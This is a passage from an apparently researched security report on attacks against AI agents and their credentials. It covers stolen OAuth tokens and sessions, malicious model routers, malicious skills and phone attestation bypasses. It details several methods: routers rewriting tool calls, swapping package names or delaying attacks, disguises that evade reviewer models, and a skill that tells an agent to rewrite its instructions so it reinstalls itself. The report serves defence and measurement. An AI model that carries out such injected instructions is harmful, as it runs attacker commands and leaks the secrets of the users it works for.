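Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft could not cancel these keys because they have no central issuer, so it asked each customer to revoke its own keys at the connected service.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Context.ai launched an AI Office Suite for consumers in June 2025. Its agents built documents and presentations and, with permission, could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and other software, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when granting permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so its security staff may not have known about the connection.

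In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer and shut the environment down. Trend Micro, another security firm, traces the intrusion to an infection in about February with Lumma, a program that steals credentials. Context.ai's statement does not mention the infection. The company did not realise that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens until 19 April, when Vercel sent it information.

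By then, the attacker had used one of the tokens to get into Vercel. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel calls the exposed variables "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that stops anyone reading a value back later. It told customers to replace any keys or passwords in unmarked variables. Arcade, which sells software for managing agents' permissions, reports that someone offered the data for sale on a criminal forum for $2 million.

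In *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, the security company Wiz calls the case a double supply-chain attack because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers. Vercel also publishes software packages on npm, and an attacker with publishing rights could have released tampered versions, as happened with the stolen LiteLLM publishing token. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

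Neither company explains how a token for a Google account led to control of a Vercel account, or says when the attacker first used the token. That date would show whether the token still worked after Context.ai closed its environment in March. It may well have, since closing the environment would not have revoked the token.

### Thefts from users' own computers

Drift and Context.ai lost credentials they were storing for customers. Attackers also steal credentials directly from users' machines with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, login cookies and credential files in bulk. Okta, which sells login systems, explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that the most useful items are session tokens, which keep a person logged in to a website. An attacker who loads a copied token into another browser needs neither the password nor the second factor.

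#### Claude sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that attackers had stolen and used their login sessions. General-purpose malware had copied the sessions along with everything else on the users' machines. Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* quotes Anthropic's explanation that someone had since "started picking the Claude sessions out of what it collected". Such a session is a person's login rather than a credential issued to an agent, but it draws on the same subscription that the person's agents may use.

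Anthropic's systems detected the activity. Users could also have noticed their usage limits seeming to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that Anthropic ended the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded extra charges it could tie to the thieves. Anthropic also warned users that signing them out did not remove the malware. If a user logs in again on the infected computer, the malware can steal the new session.

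Okta measured how many stolen sessions might still work. It examined data from 5,871 infected machines, posted on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026, and found 561 different Anthropic tokens. Of these, 164 (29%) had not expired. For Google, the share was 94%, or 9,213 of 9,829 tokens. Google's sessions may last longer, although the age of the thefts could also explain some of the difference. Both counts of unexpired tokens are upper limits on the number of usable ones, because a provider can revoke a token before it expires.

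Other reports suggest that attackers increasingly steal credentials to use the AI services themselves. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have been harvesting AI access tokens to run models at someone else's expense. In October 2026, the maker of the coding agent OpenCode said that a breach of its Console service may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026).

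#### OpenClaw files

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that malware had copied a user's OpenClaw folder. The stolen files included a gateway token, which gives access to the program that controls the agent, and a private key that identifies the user's device. The malware also took the agent's memory files, which probably contained notes on the user's messages and appointments.

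Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which has been on sale since 2018. It collected the OpenClaw files through a general search for folders likely to contain secrets, so the thief may not have known what OpenClaw was. The theft is confirmed, but Hudson Rock does not report any misuse of the files, only several things an attacker could do with them. The gateway token would let an attacker connect to the agent remotely only if the owner had left the agent reachable from the internet.

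A flaw in OpenClaw itself, CVE-2026-25253, gave attackers another way to steal the gateway token. Before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's browser control page accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it automatically, sending the stored token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and wait for someone to click it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway, loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from its own machine, because the victim's browser was on that machine.

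No source confirms that criminals stole tokens this way. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that rated exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept). The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* found no confirmed widespread exploitation. The flaw therefore belongs with laboratory demonstrations and is not in the table below.

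### The cases compared

| | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Claude sessions | OpenClaw files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | OAuth access and refresh tokens | OAuth token for a Google Workspace account | Login session token | Gateway token and device private key |
| Where stored | Drift's AWS environment | Context.ai's AWS environment | User's computer | Files on user's computer |
| How taken | Intrusion that began in Salesloft's GitHub account | Intrusion into AWS, possibly after a Lumma infection | General-purpose infostealers | General-purpose infostealer, probably Vidar |
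| How long valid | Salesforce tokens until 20 August 2025; email tokens until about 28 August | Not published | Until expiry or forced sign-out | Not published |
| What it opened | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | Employee's accounts, then customers' environment variables | Victim's Claude account and paid usage | Potentially the agent and paired services; no use reported |
| What exposed the misuse | Salesloft "detected a security issue"; details not published | Not published | Unusual account activity | No misuse reported; Hudson Rock found the theft |
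| Who could revoke it | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google; customers for API keys | The employee, Vercel's administrators or Google | Anthropic or the user | The user |

The row on how the misuse came to light is the weakest because Salesloft and Vercel both describe what their investigations found, but not what prompted them. Knowing what prompted the investigations would help other companies decide what to watch for.

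The attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes, so even a token that lasted an hour would have been enough for the export. But the attacker logged in on four different days between 12 and 17 August, and a short-lived token would not have lasted that long unless the attacker could renew it.

### Three things called replay

People use the word "replay" for three different acts, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

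Attackers most often use a stolen credential by attaching a copied token to new requests of their own, as in the Claude thefts and the attack on Cloudflare's Salesforce account. They can request anything the token permits, including things its owner never requested, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

An attacker with a stolen refresh token can obtain new access tokens, often repeatedly, so it makes little difference when any one of them expires, and the owner has to cancel the refresh token as well. The Drift attacker stole both refresh tokens and OAuth access tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025), so it mattered that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both. The four logins at Cloudflare are consistent with repeated renewal, but no one has publicly reported whether the attacker renewed any tokens.

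In the oldest sense of "replay", an attacker records a complete request, such as an instruction to pay a supplier, and sends it again unchanged. This can work even if the attacker cannot read the message or create a new one. A service can prevent it by giving each message a unique number and refusing to accept the same number twice, but that would not have hindered the Drift attacker, who wrote new requests. None of the cases in the table involved a resent message. The OpenClaw private key poses a different danger, because its holder could sign new messages in the device's name.

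### Whether the agent mattered

The Drift attack depended very little on the product being an AI agent. The attacker took ordinary integration tokens from a server and didn't need to deceive Drift's language model or even send it a message. A scheduling tool with the same access to Salesforce would have exposed the same records. A security executive quoted by CyberScoop called the abuse of OAuth tokens and connections between cloud services a long-known blind spot, though the scale of this attack surprised him. Arcade makes a similar point about Context.ai. It blames the old problem of one company holding many tokens with broad access, and rules out prompt injection or a model fault.

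Agents still plausibly make the old problem worse. A conventional integration does a fixed job, such as copying meetings into a calendar, so its developer can work out in advance which permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent has to handle whatever the user asks for, so its developer is tempted to request every permission at the start. The user has a reason to agree, because each refusal makes the agent less useful. If the product succeeds, its developer ends up holding powerful tokens for many people.

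Context.ai is the best evidence for this among the cases here. The company held the tokens because its agents were supposed to act in other applications, and the Vercel employee had granted very broad access. Vercel believes the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of the product's users across many organisations. Context.ai says Vercel's own settings also appear to have contributed, by letting an employee give an outside product such broad permissions in Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but if it is right, a non-AI product could have obtained the same permissions.

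The Drift incident supports only part of the argument. It shows the danger of storing many customers' tokens together, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Drift had wider permissions than a non-AI sales tool would have had. Settling the question would require comparing agents' permissions with those of conventional products that do similar work, and none of these incident reports includes such a comparison.

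Agents may also make stolen tokens harder to spot. Drift ran on servers with known IP addresses, so its customers could later separate its requests from the attacker's. A personal agent on a laptop may connect from home, the office or a hotel, so an unfamiliar IP address would be weaker evidence of theft.

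## Field measurements: relay services and agent extensions

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed, so researchers have to search for attacks to learn how common they are. Several groups did so in 2026. Some signed up for routers, also called relays, and monitored the responses. Others examined skills, the small packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent to teach it a task.

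### What a router can read and change

A router can read and change everything that passes through it, because the agent's encrypted connection ends there and a second one begins. This traffic includes the files the agent has read and sometimes the machine's environment variables.

Routers also buy access from other routers. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, an account of the largest router study, Crosley (2026) repeats the study's example of a developer who buys cheap access from a reseller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The reseller uses a wholesaler, the wholesaler uses the large commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to the company that runs the model. Each of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer knows only about the reseller.

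### A survey of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). They bought access to the paid routers on Taobao, on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected the free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley, most of the sample came from Chinese-language sources, and two open-source templates account for most of the free routers.

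The researchers opened an account on each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox. The agent worked on randomly selected command-line tasks, some written for the study and some from a public benchmark. These tasks involve installing packages, running commands and handling files, which gave a malicious router many opportunities for tampering. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent then sorted the suspicious runs into harmless, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious.

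The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call to contain an attacker-controlled command or package, so harmless reformatting did not count. To detect theft, they passed canary AWS keys, which nobody else had any reason to use, through the routers and watched for activity on them. They also planted the private key to a small cryptocurrency wallet.

One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. One of the free routers began only after 50 requests, and another did so only when the agent was running with automatic approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Seventeen free routers led to the use of a planted AWS key, and one free router led to the emptying of a wallet that held less than $50.

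The AWS result has few innocent explanations, and it is probably an undercount, because a router that stores stolen keys for later, or whose operator recognises a canary, looks the same as an honest one. The thieves are also hard to identify. If a router buys from another router, the thief could be anywhere along the chain, so 17 is the number of services through which a key leaked, which may differ from the number of dishonest operators.

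#### How much 9 out of 428 can show

Nine of 428 is 2.1%. If the routers were a random sample, the Wilson formula would give a 95% confidence interval for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of routers and z is 1.96. For all 428 routers, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 4%. For the paid routers, where the count was 1 of 28, it runs from about 0.6% to 18%, which is too wide to show whether paying makes a user safer.

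No paid router used an AWS canary, but this is weak evidence too. The rate among free routers was 17 of 400, or 4.25%. If paid routers had the same rate, the chance of finding none in a sample of 28 would be

(1 − 0.0425)²⁸ ≈ 0.30

The sample was not random, however, and the intervals account only for random sampling error. The study left out corporate and invitation-only routers, as well as OpenRouter and LiteLLM, which probably carry far more traffic than a typical free router. Some of the free routers may have the same operator, in which case there are fewer than 400 independent observations. The 2.1% figure is best read as describing one cheap and loosely run part of the market in early 2026.

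The tests could also miss attacks by the routers they did cover. A router that waits for 50 requests before attacking will pass a test of ten, and one that waits for 5,000, or for a particular customer, could have passed this test. Liu and colleagues could find only the triggers that their own tasks set off, so the count of nine is closer to a minimum for the sample than to a best estimate.

### Leaked keys and decoy routers

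A benign router can still expose its users if it depends on a stolen key or an insecure supplier. Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments on this.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with router operators. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure usage. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several other credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had used the key.

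In the other experiment, the researchers set up badly secured decoy routers on 20 web domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other services then began sending their users' requests through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, involving 398 projects or machines.

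The researchers could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so the inserted command would have run immediately, and a malicious operator would not have needed to delay or disguise it.

The 91% share is much higher than the roughly 20% to 40% that Anthropic reported for full automatic approval in Claude Code. However, the two figures cover different products and different people, and the decoys received only traffic that had already passed through insecure services. One heavy user could also account for many sessions. The 91% suggests that users with the least trustworthy connections have often turned off approval, but it doesn't show how most people run coding agents.

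### What the agents did with altered replies

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router, called Mine, and placed it between a model and the agent clients OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. It carried out four attacks. It could replace a command, for example by changing the address from which the agent downloads an installer. It could change a package name, so that a request for the Python library "requests" became one for "reqeusts". It could hold an attack back until a chosen condition was met, or leave the traffic unchanged and copy any secrets in it.

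Each attack ran on 1,000 requests per client. None of the four clients checked whether the reply matched what the model had produced. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and altered package names 99.6% of the time. Crosley points out that these figures measure compatibility, not successful attacks, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped a command.

#### Three defences on the user's machine

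The same study tested three defences that users can install without help from the model provider. An allowlist gate blocks shell commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky command patterns or unusually random text. A transparency log records each request and response for later investigation.

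| Defence | Altered commands | Altered package names | Conditional attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, as it blocks nothing |

The researchers generated all the test calls with their own scripts, so real traffic may give different results. The gate's perfect score also depends on the attacker not knowing about it. In a separate test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, by hosting the malicious file on an approved website or by planting a script that a harmless-looking command would run later. Crosley adds that the gate needs a list of packages as well as websites, since a package with a misspelled name still comes from the approved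 registry.

Anomaly screening has a less obvious problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and one is an attack. With a false-positive rate of 6.7%, the expected number of false alarms is

999 × 0.067 ≈ 67

The chance of catching the one altered command is 89%, so the probability that any given alarm is real is

0.89 / (0.89 + 67) ≈ 0.013

or about 1 in 76. If the router is honest, as most in the survey appeared to be, every alarm is false. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after they had seen fifty or more prompts, so it is doubtful that people would examine the 67th alarm with much care.

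A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the altered package names. At the same rate, the gate would raise about ten false alarms per 1,000 calls. All of its false positives in the test were downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. A company could add those sites, but each addition gives an attacker another approved place to hide a file.

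#### Signed responses from the provider

None of these defences can show that a tool call came from the model. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that the provider sign each response, much as mail servers sign email. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a random number chosen by the client for that request. The random number would prevent a router from passing off an old signed response as a new one. The client would check the signature before running anything, and the check would fail if a router had changed even one letter of a package name.

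A router that converts between different providers' formats would have to pass on the original signed content along with its converted version. The larger obstacle is that providers have to adopt the scheme, and in April 2026 the researchers knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

Signatures would also not stop a router from stealing secrets, because it reads the request before the provider signs anything. One remedy is to run the router inside trusted hardware, as Xie and colleagues did, so that its operator cannot read the requests.

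### Two later studies

Two later studies appear to disagree with parts of this picture. In July, Fu and colleagues found the agents' defences much weaker than the 100% in the table above. In November, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial routers and found no injected code. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested.

| | Liu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
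|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Subject | Behaviour of routers on sale or free online | Effect of a malicious router on coding agents | Whether routers deliver the advertised service |
| Routers | 28 paid, 400 free | One, built for the experiment | 20 commercial services |
| Workload | Agent tasks with planted credentials | 400 injections in each of three coding tasks | Separate requests, with no tool calls executed |
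| Main security result | 9 routers injected code | Agents blocked no injections without added defences | No confirmed injections in 3,332 responses |

#### Attacks on coding agents

Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each one into three real bug-fixing tasks, giving 1,200 runs per configuration. They replayed recorded model responses so that any difference between runs came from the injection and not from variation in the model's responses.

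The researchers disguised the malicious tool calls at four levels. In the simplest, the router replaced the whole reply with the malicious call. In the next two, it added the call to an otherwise genuine reply or rewrote the explanation to match. In the most elaborate, the router used its own copy of the model to generate a new reply word by word, blending the probabilities of an honest answer with those of an answer containing the attack. This left no visible join between genuine and inserted text.

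None of the agents blocked any injection at any level, even with stricter built-in settings. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed only to read files, but it enforces that limit through instructions to the model, which do not stop a tool call that the router inserts afterwards. Several agents have an automatic reviewer, but its requests passed through the same router. The experiment did not test the mode in which a person approves each command, so this result applies only to automated operation.

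Users would have had trouble noticing the attacks from the results, because an agent could fix a bug and run the attacker's command in the same session. With the crudest disguise, the agents' success rate on the original tasks fell by less than one percentage point for two of the models tested and by about seven points for the other two.

The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. An allowlist of websites and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the injections, compared with 100% in the earlier study. The earlier study tested only attacks that changed a download address or a package name, which an allowlist can recognise. A quarter of the 400 injections inserted faulty code, another quarter stole private data, and many wrote or edited files without naming any website or package, which left the allowlist nothing to check. The 100% result is fair for a narrow group of attacks, but 31%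 to 44% is a better guide to what an attacker with full control of the replies could do.

The other defence was a separate model that reviewed each call over a direct connection, bypassing the router. It stopped between 39% and 64% of injections, depending on the model and the disguise. All four reviewing models did best against the crudest disguise. These figures come from three tasks, with each injection tried once per task and configuration, so small differences between the reviewers mean little. The finding that every reviewer missed at least a third of the attacks is more reliable.

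#### Twenty commercial routers

Wu and colleagues found candidate routers through chatbots, community lists and web searches. They chose those that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, had an English website and accepted a credit card or PayPal. They sent each router ordinary requests for code and setup instructions, and repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Automated screens flagged some replies as suspicious, but two of the researchers judged all the flagged replies harmless.

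With no injections in 3,332 responses, the researchers calculate an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of confirmed injections. This assumes that the responses were independent, but they came from only 20 services, and a dishonest operator would affect many responses at once. If one counts services instead, finding none in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. At the earlier survey's rate of 2.1%, the chance of finding no malicious router among 20 would be

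(1 − 0.021)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

so the result does not contradict the survey. The workloads were different too. Wu and colleagues planted no credentials and did not run long agent sessions, so a router that attacks only automated coding sessions would have had nothing to attack. They warn against pooling their rates with the earlier ones for the same reasons.

Four routers returned a total of 30 calls to a tool that the request had explicitly forbidden, and 24 of those calls came from one service. The official providers returned none, and none appeared in the second round. It is unclear whether the routers inserted the calls or passed on a model's mistake. In either case, an agent that executes every call it receives would have run them, so the client has to enforce its own tool permissions.

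Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. One question counted as 36 tokens at OpenAI and 4,416 at two of the routers. Hidden instructions added to each request would explain the surplus, and so would false accounting. The researchers could compare the surplus with the account balance at only one router, and there the customer paid for it. Wu and colleagues note that a provider's signature on the answer would not show whether the final charge was right.

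Price was an unreliable guide to quality. Seven of the ten cheaper routers gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers also could not tell whether a router had substituted another model or only changed the instructions given to the official one.

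### A flaw in self-hosted routers

A company that runs its own router avoids unknown operators but has to protect a machine that holds all its provider keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how any logged-in user of a LiteLLM router could make it send those keys to a server of the user's choice. This was a mistake in LiteLLM's genuine code, not an altered release like those of March 2026.

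A LiteLLM router stores the provider keys and gives each user a separate, limited key. A user's request can include settings, such as the address to which the router should send it. LiteLLM checked for dangerous settings using a list of forbidden names, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested within other fields. A user could therefore include their own server's address in a request, and the router would send the company's provider key to that server. The user could also make the router send requests to internal services that the user could not reach directly.

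OSV rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity, partly because the attacker needs a login. Every agent that uses the router has a login, so this barrier is fairly low. An attacker who compromised one developer's laptop could have used that developer's limited key to get the whole company's keys.

LiteLLM published most of the fixed versions on 9 August 2026, more than two weeks before its public advisory. Versions 1.97.0 and later do not have the flaw, and several older series have their own fixes. Crosley advises companies to replace their provider keys as well as update if they gave access to people they did not fully trust. The database entry describes what an attacker could do but records no thefts.

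### Malicious skills

A skill usually consists of a text file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for when and how the agent should do a task. Some skills also include a few scripts. People share skills through public registries, as they do software packages. A malicious skill can include a harmful program or instructions for the agent to download one. The second method combines prompt injection with ordinary malware.

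Zenity (2026), which sells security products for agents, announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Its researchers gave each skill to a working agent in a sandbox containing fake credentials and sensitive-looking files, then recorded what the agent did. They judged a skill by comparing its behaviour with its description. This can catch a skill that has harmless-looking text but fetches its real instructions from the web when it runs.

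Zenity's *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else* reports finding "dozens" of dangerous skills among the "thousands" tested, which is too vague to give a rate. More than 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run a file from an attacker's server. One told the agent to rewrite its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. A skill could also run harmlessly in the sandbox and attack later, as some of the routers did.

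#### What counts as malicious

Rates published by other researchers vary widely. In *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), Jia, Zhao and colleagues downloaded 1.43 million skills listed by the SkillsMP registry on 6 June 2026 and searched for ones that security companies had already reported as malicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the results of a scan by the antivirus company ESET. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early figure from Bitdefender, another antivirus company.

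| Research | Skills examined | Skills counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 1,434,046 | 194 that were on published lists of malicious skills or depended on one that was | 0.014% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 "directly malicious" | About 0.3% |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first few weeks | Skills with a malicious payload | About 17% |

The highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest. A search for known threats misses unreported ones, so 0.014% is almost certainly too low an estimate for all malicious skills. Bitdefender sampled one young platform during a wave of attacks, so its 17% rate can't be generalized to all skills. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as malicious. ESET's would rise to about 3% if it included the roughly 25,000 other skills it flagged as suspicious.

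Jia and colleagues mainly studied the dependencies of skills, which can include other skills, software packages and MCP servers. Only 1.4% of skills have a field that lists them, so the researchers wrote a program that infers them from a skill's text and scripts. On a hand-labelled test set, about 92% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 98% of the real ones. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 listed no packages and only three other skills, but through those skills it could bring in 1,754 packages.

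A person who reads only the skill they are about to install can miss a dangerous dependency. Of the 194 skills linked to a known malicious skill, 26 (13.4%) were linked only through a dependency. The researchers also searched for risky patterns. They found 6,097 skills linked to commands that download and run a program, 64% of them only through dependencies. Many legitimate installers work this way, and the researchers treat the matches as reasons to look more closely, not as confirmed attacks.

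#### Why installs are not victims

Install counts are the most quoted figures in this area but probably the least informative. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of credential-stealing skills on skills.sh, a Vercel registry. The malware searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets. By 2 August 2026, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family.

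Zenity Labs warns that these counters do not represent unique users, and automated installs can inflate them, just as they inflate package downloads. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied genuine skills under similar names and added the malicious code only after the downloads had built up. Anyone who installed a copy before then and never updated it may have had a harmless version. Even a malicious version steals nothing until something triggers it, and some people who installed the skill may never have used it.

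Zenity itself confuses installs with machines in its marketing. Its announcement says another malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs over several months, but its product page says the skill reached 250,000 "machines". Nobody has published a count of machines or stolen credentials for either case.

The counters can also undercount users, because developers often copy skills from one code repository to another, and a registry may not count these copies or be able to remove them. Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills that Zenity identified, but TechRadar reports that users still had to delete their installed copies themselves. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill still available in another developer's collection. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, the MCP server that stole emails, about nine months after its removal from npm.

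## Laboratory demonstrations on rooted phones and developer machines

Researchers can sign up for a router or download a skill, but they can't inspect strangers' phones and laptops in the same way. Much of the evidence about compromised machines therefore comes from demonstrations on researchers' own equipment. In August 2026, the security company Quarkslab showed how a server could mistake a rooted phone for a healthy one. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described an attack on an initially healthy developer machine running software that trusted any connection from that machine.

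### What rooting and jailbreaking remove

A phone's operating system normally stops apps from reading each other's files and memory. Android's administrator account, called root, can override this separation, and most phones don't let their owners use it. Rooting a phone makes the account available to the owner and to any software that can gain access to it. Jailbreaking an iPhone has much the same effect. Apple's *Unauthorized modification of iOS* warns that jailbreaking removes security layers that protect personal information.

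Phones also check that an app has a valid signature from its developer, to detect tampering. A jailbroken iPhone can run code that Apple has not approved. Guardsquare (2025), which sells protection for mobile apps, points out that software with elevated privileges can also alter a running app's code in memory and the system libraries it uses. The installed file is unchanged, so its signature is still valid.

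Root access exposes any token that an app keeps in its files or memory. Keys in the phone's secure hardware are safer. Le Guevel (2026), in *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair*, explains that such a key stays inside the hardware and the operating system only sends commands to the hardware. A hostile operating system can't copy the key, but it can send its own commands, such as one to sign a payment. The attacker can do this only while controlling the phone, whereas a copied token can still be used after the attacker loses control.

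A-SIT Plus' developer guide, *Threat Models and Risks*, recommends that apps require a fingerprint or face scan each time they use a key for a sensitive operation. This is awkward for an agent, which is supposed to work while its owner does something else. The hardware isn't perfect either. Le Guevel cites researchers who extracted keys from Qualcomm's secure hardware and others who broke the key protection on Samsung phones.

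### What an agent on such a phone inherits

*From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how nine phone agents work. In its example, a user asks an agent to send John a WeChat message about a 3 p.m. meeting. The agent reads the screen from a screenshot or from Android's description of the buttons and text. It chooses the next step, taps or types, and then reads the screen again to check whether the step worked. Such an agent can use almost any app, including apps whose makers never planned for agents.

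On a rooted phone, hostile software could read the same screens as the agent and copy its tokens. It could also change the code that turns the model's decisions into taps, so that when the model chooses John as the recipient, the message goes to somebody else. The final check might not reveal the change, because it relies on a screenshot that the hostile software could replace.

### How a server checks a phone

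An app's own checks for rooting are vulnerable to tampering, like any check that runs on a hostile machine. A-SIT Plus describes a public project that tried to remove them from an Austrian government app. Developers therefore have the app's server decide whether to trust the phone, using a signed statement about it from Google's Play Integrity or Apple's App Attest.

A payment company can use Google's Play Integrity service to check a phone before its server accepts an agent's request to send money. The app gets a random number from the server or computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the payment request, then passes this value to Google's service. The service examines the app and the phone and returns a verdict, which the app forwards to the server.

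Google's *Integrity verdicts* tells developers to check the request details first. The server checks that the random number or hash matches the one it expects and that the verdict is recent. It then checks that Google recognises the app as a version distributed through its store and that the phone has a suitable label. On Android 13 and later, the standard label requires hardware-backed proof that the phone has a certified operating system and a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Rooting usually involves unlocking the bootloader, so an ordinary rooted phone doesn't get this label. A stricter label also requires security updates from the past year.

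With App Attest, Apple vouches once for a key held in the device's secure hardware, and the app then uses the key to sign later requests. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* sets out the server's part. The server sends a one-time challenge, c, and Apple issues a certificate for the new key that contains the value

SHA-256(A ‖ SHA-256(c))

Here SHA-256 is a hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and A is a record that includes the app's identity, a counter and a fingerprint of the key. The server computes the same value. Changing the challenge or any part of A would change this value. The server also checks that the certificate leads back to Apple, that A contains the right app identity and that the counter is zero. It then checks that no other user has registered the key before saving the key's public half.

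When the agent later asks to send money, the app signs

SHA-256(A′ ‖ SHA-256(request))

where A′ is a shorter record with a higher counter, and the request includes a new challenge. If somebody alters the amount, the signature no longer matches. If somebody sends the same request twice, the counter and the challenge are both out of date.

| Check | Play Integrity | App Attest | What it rules out |
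|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Random number or request hash, and the time | One-time challenge | Reuse of an old statement |
| App identity | Match with Google Play's records | Hash of the app's ID | A modified copy signed by somebody else |
| Device state | Certified system and locked bootloader | Key held in genuine Apple hardware; on Macs, two system protections switched on | Emulators and, on Android, ordinary rooted phones |
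| Request content | Hash of the request | Signature and rising counter | A request altered on its way to the server |

Android measures the boot process before the operating system starts, so these checks show how the phone started but not what has happened to it since. A-SIT Plus warns that attestation cannot detect an attacker who gains root through an unknown flaw.

It is harder to judge how well App Attest detects jailbreaking, because Apple's list of server checks has no field for it. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer answered Lou about other weaknesses, but nobody answered a question about jailbroken phones. In another thread, *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application using App Attest?*, an Apple support engineer did not know how Apple's server recognises an unofficial copy of an app, and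 found nothing about App Attest in the company's security guide.

### Quarkslab's demonstration

Le Guevel of Quarkslab tested Android's built-in hardware attestation, which an app's server can use without a verdict from Play Integrity. The phone's secure hardware creates a key and signs a certificate that describes the key and the phone's state at boot. The server then checks that the signatures lead back to Google.

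Le Guevel built a server and an app that had to pass attestation. The server correctly rejected the app on a rooted phone because the bootloader was unlocked. Le Guevel then had a second, unmodified phone produce the certificate. The app on the rooted phone presented it as its own, and the server accepted it. The certificate was genuine and contained the server's fresh challenge, so Le Guevel did not have to break any cryptography or steal a key.

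The server treated the certificate as describing the phone that presented it. It could not check this, because nothing in an Android certificate ties it to a particular connection. The fresh challenge prevented Le Guevel from using an old certificate, but not from obtaining a new one on another phone.

#### What the attack needed

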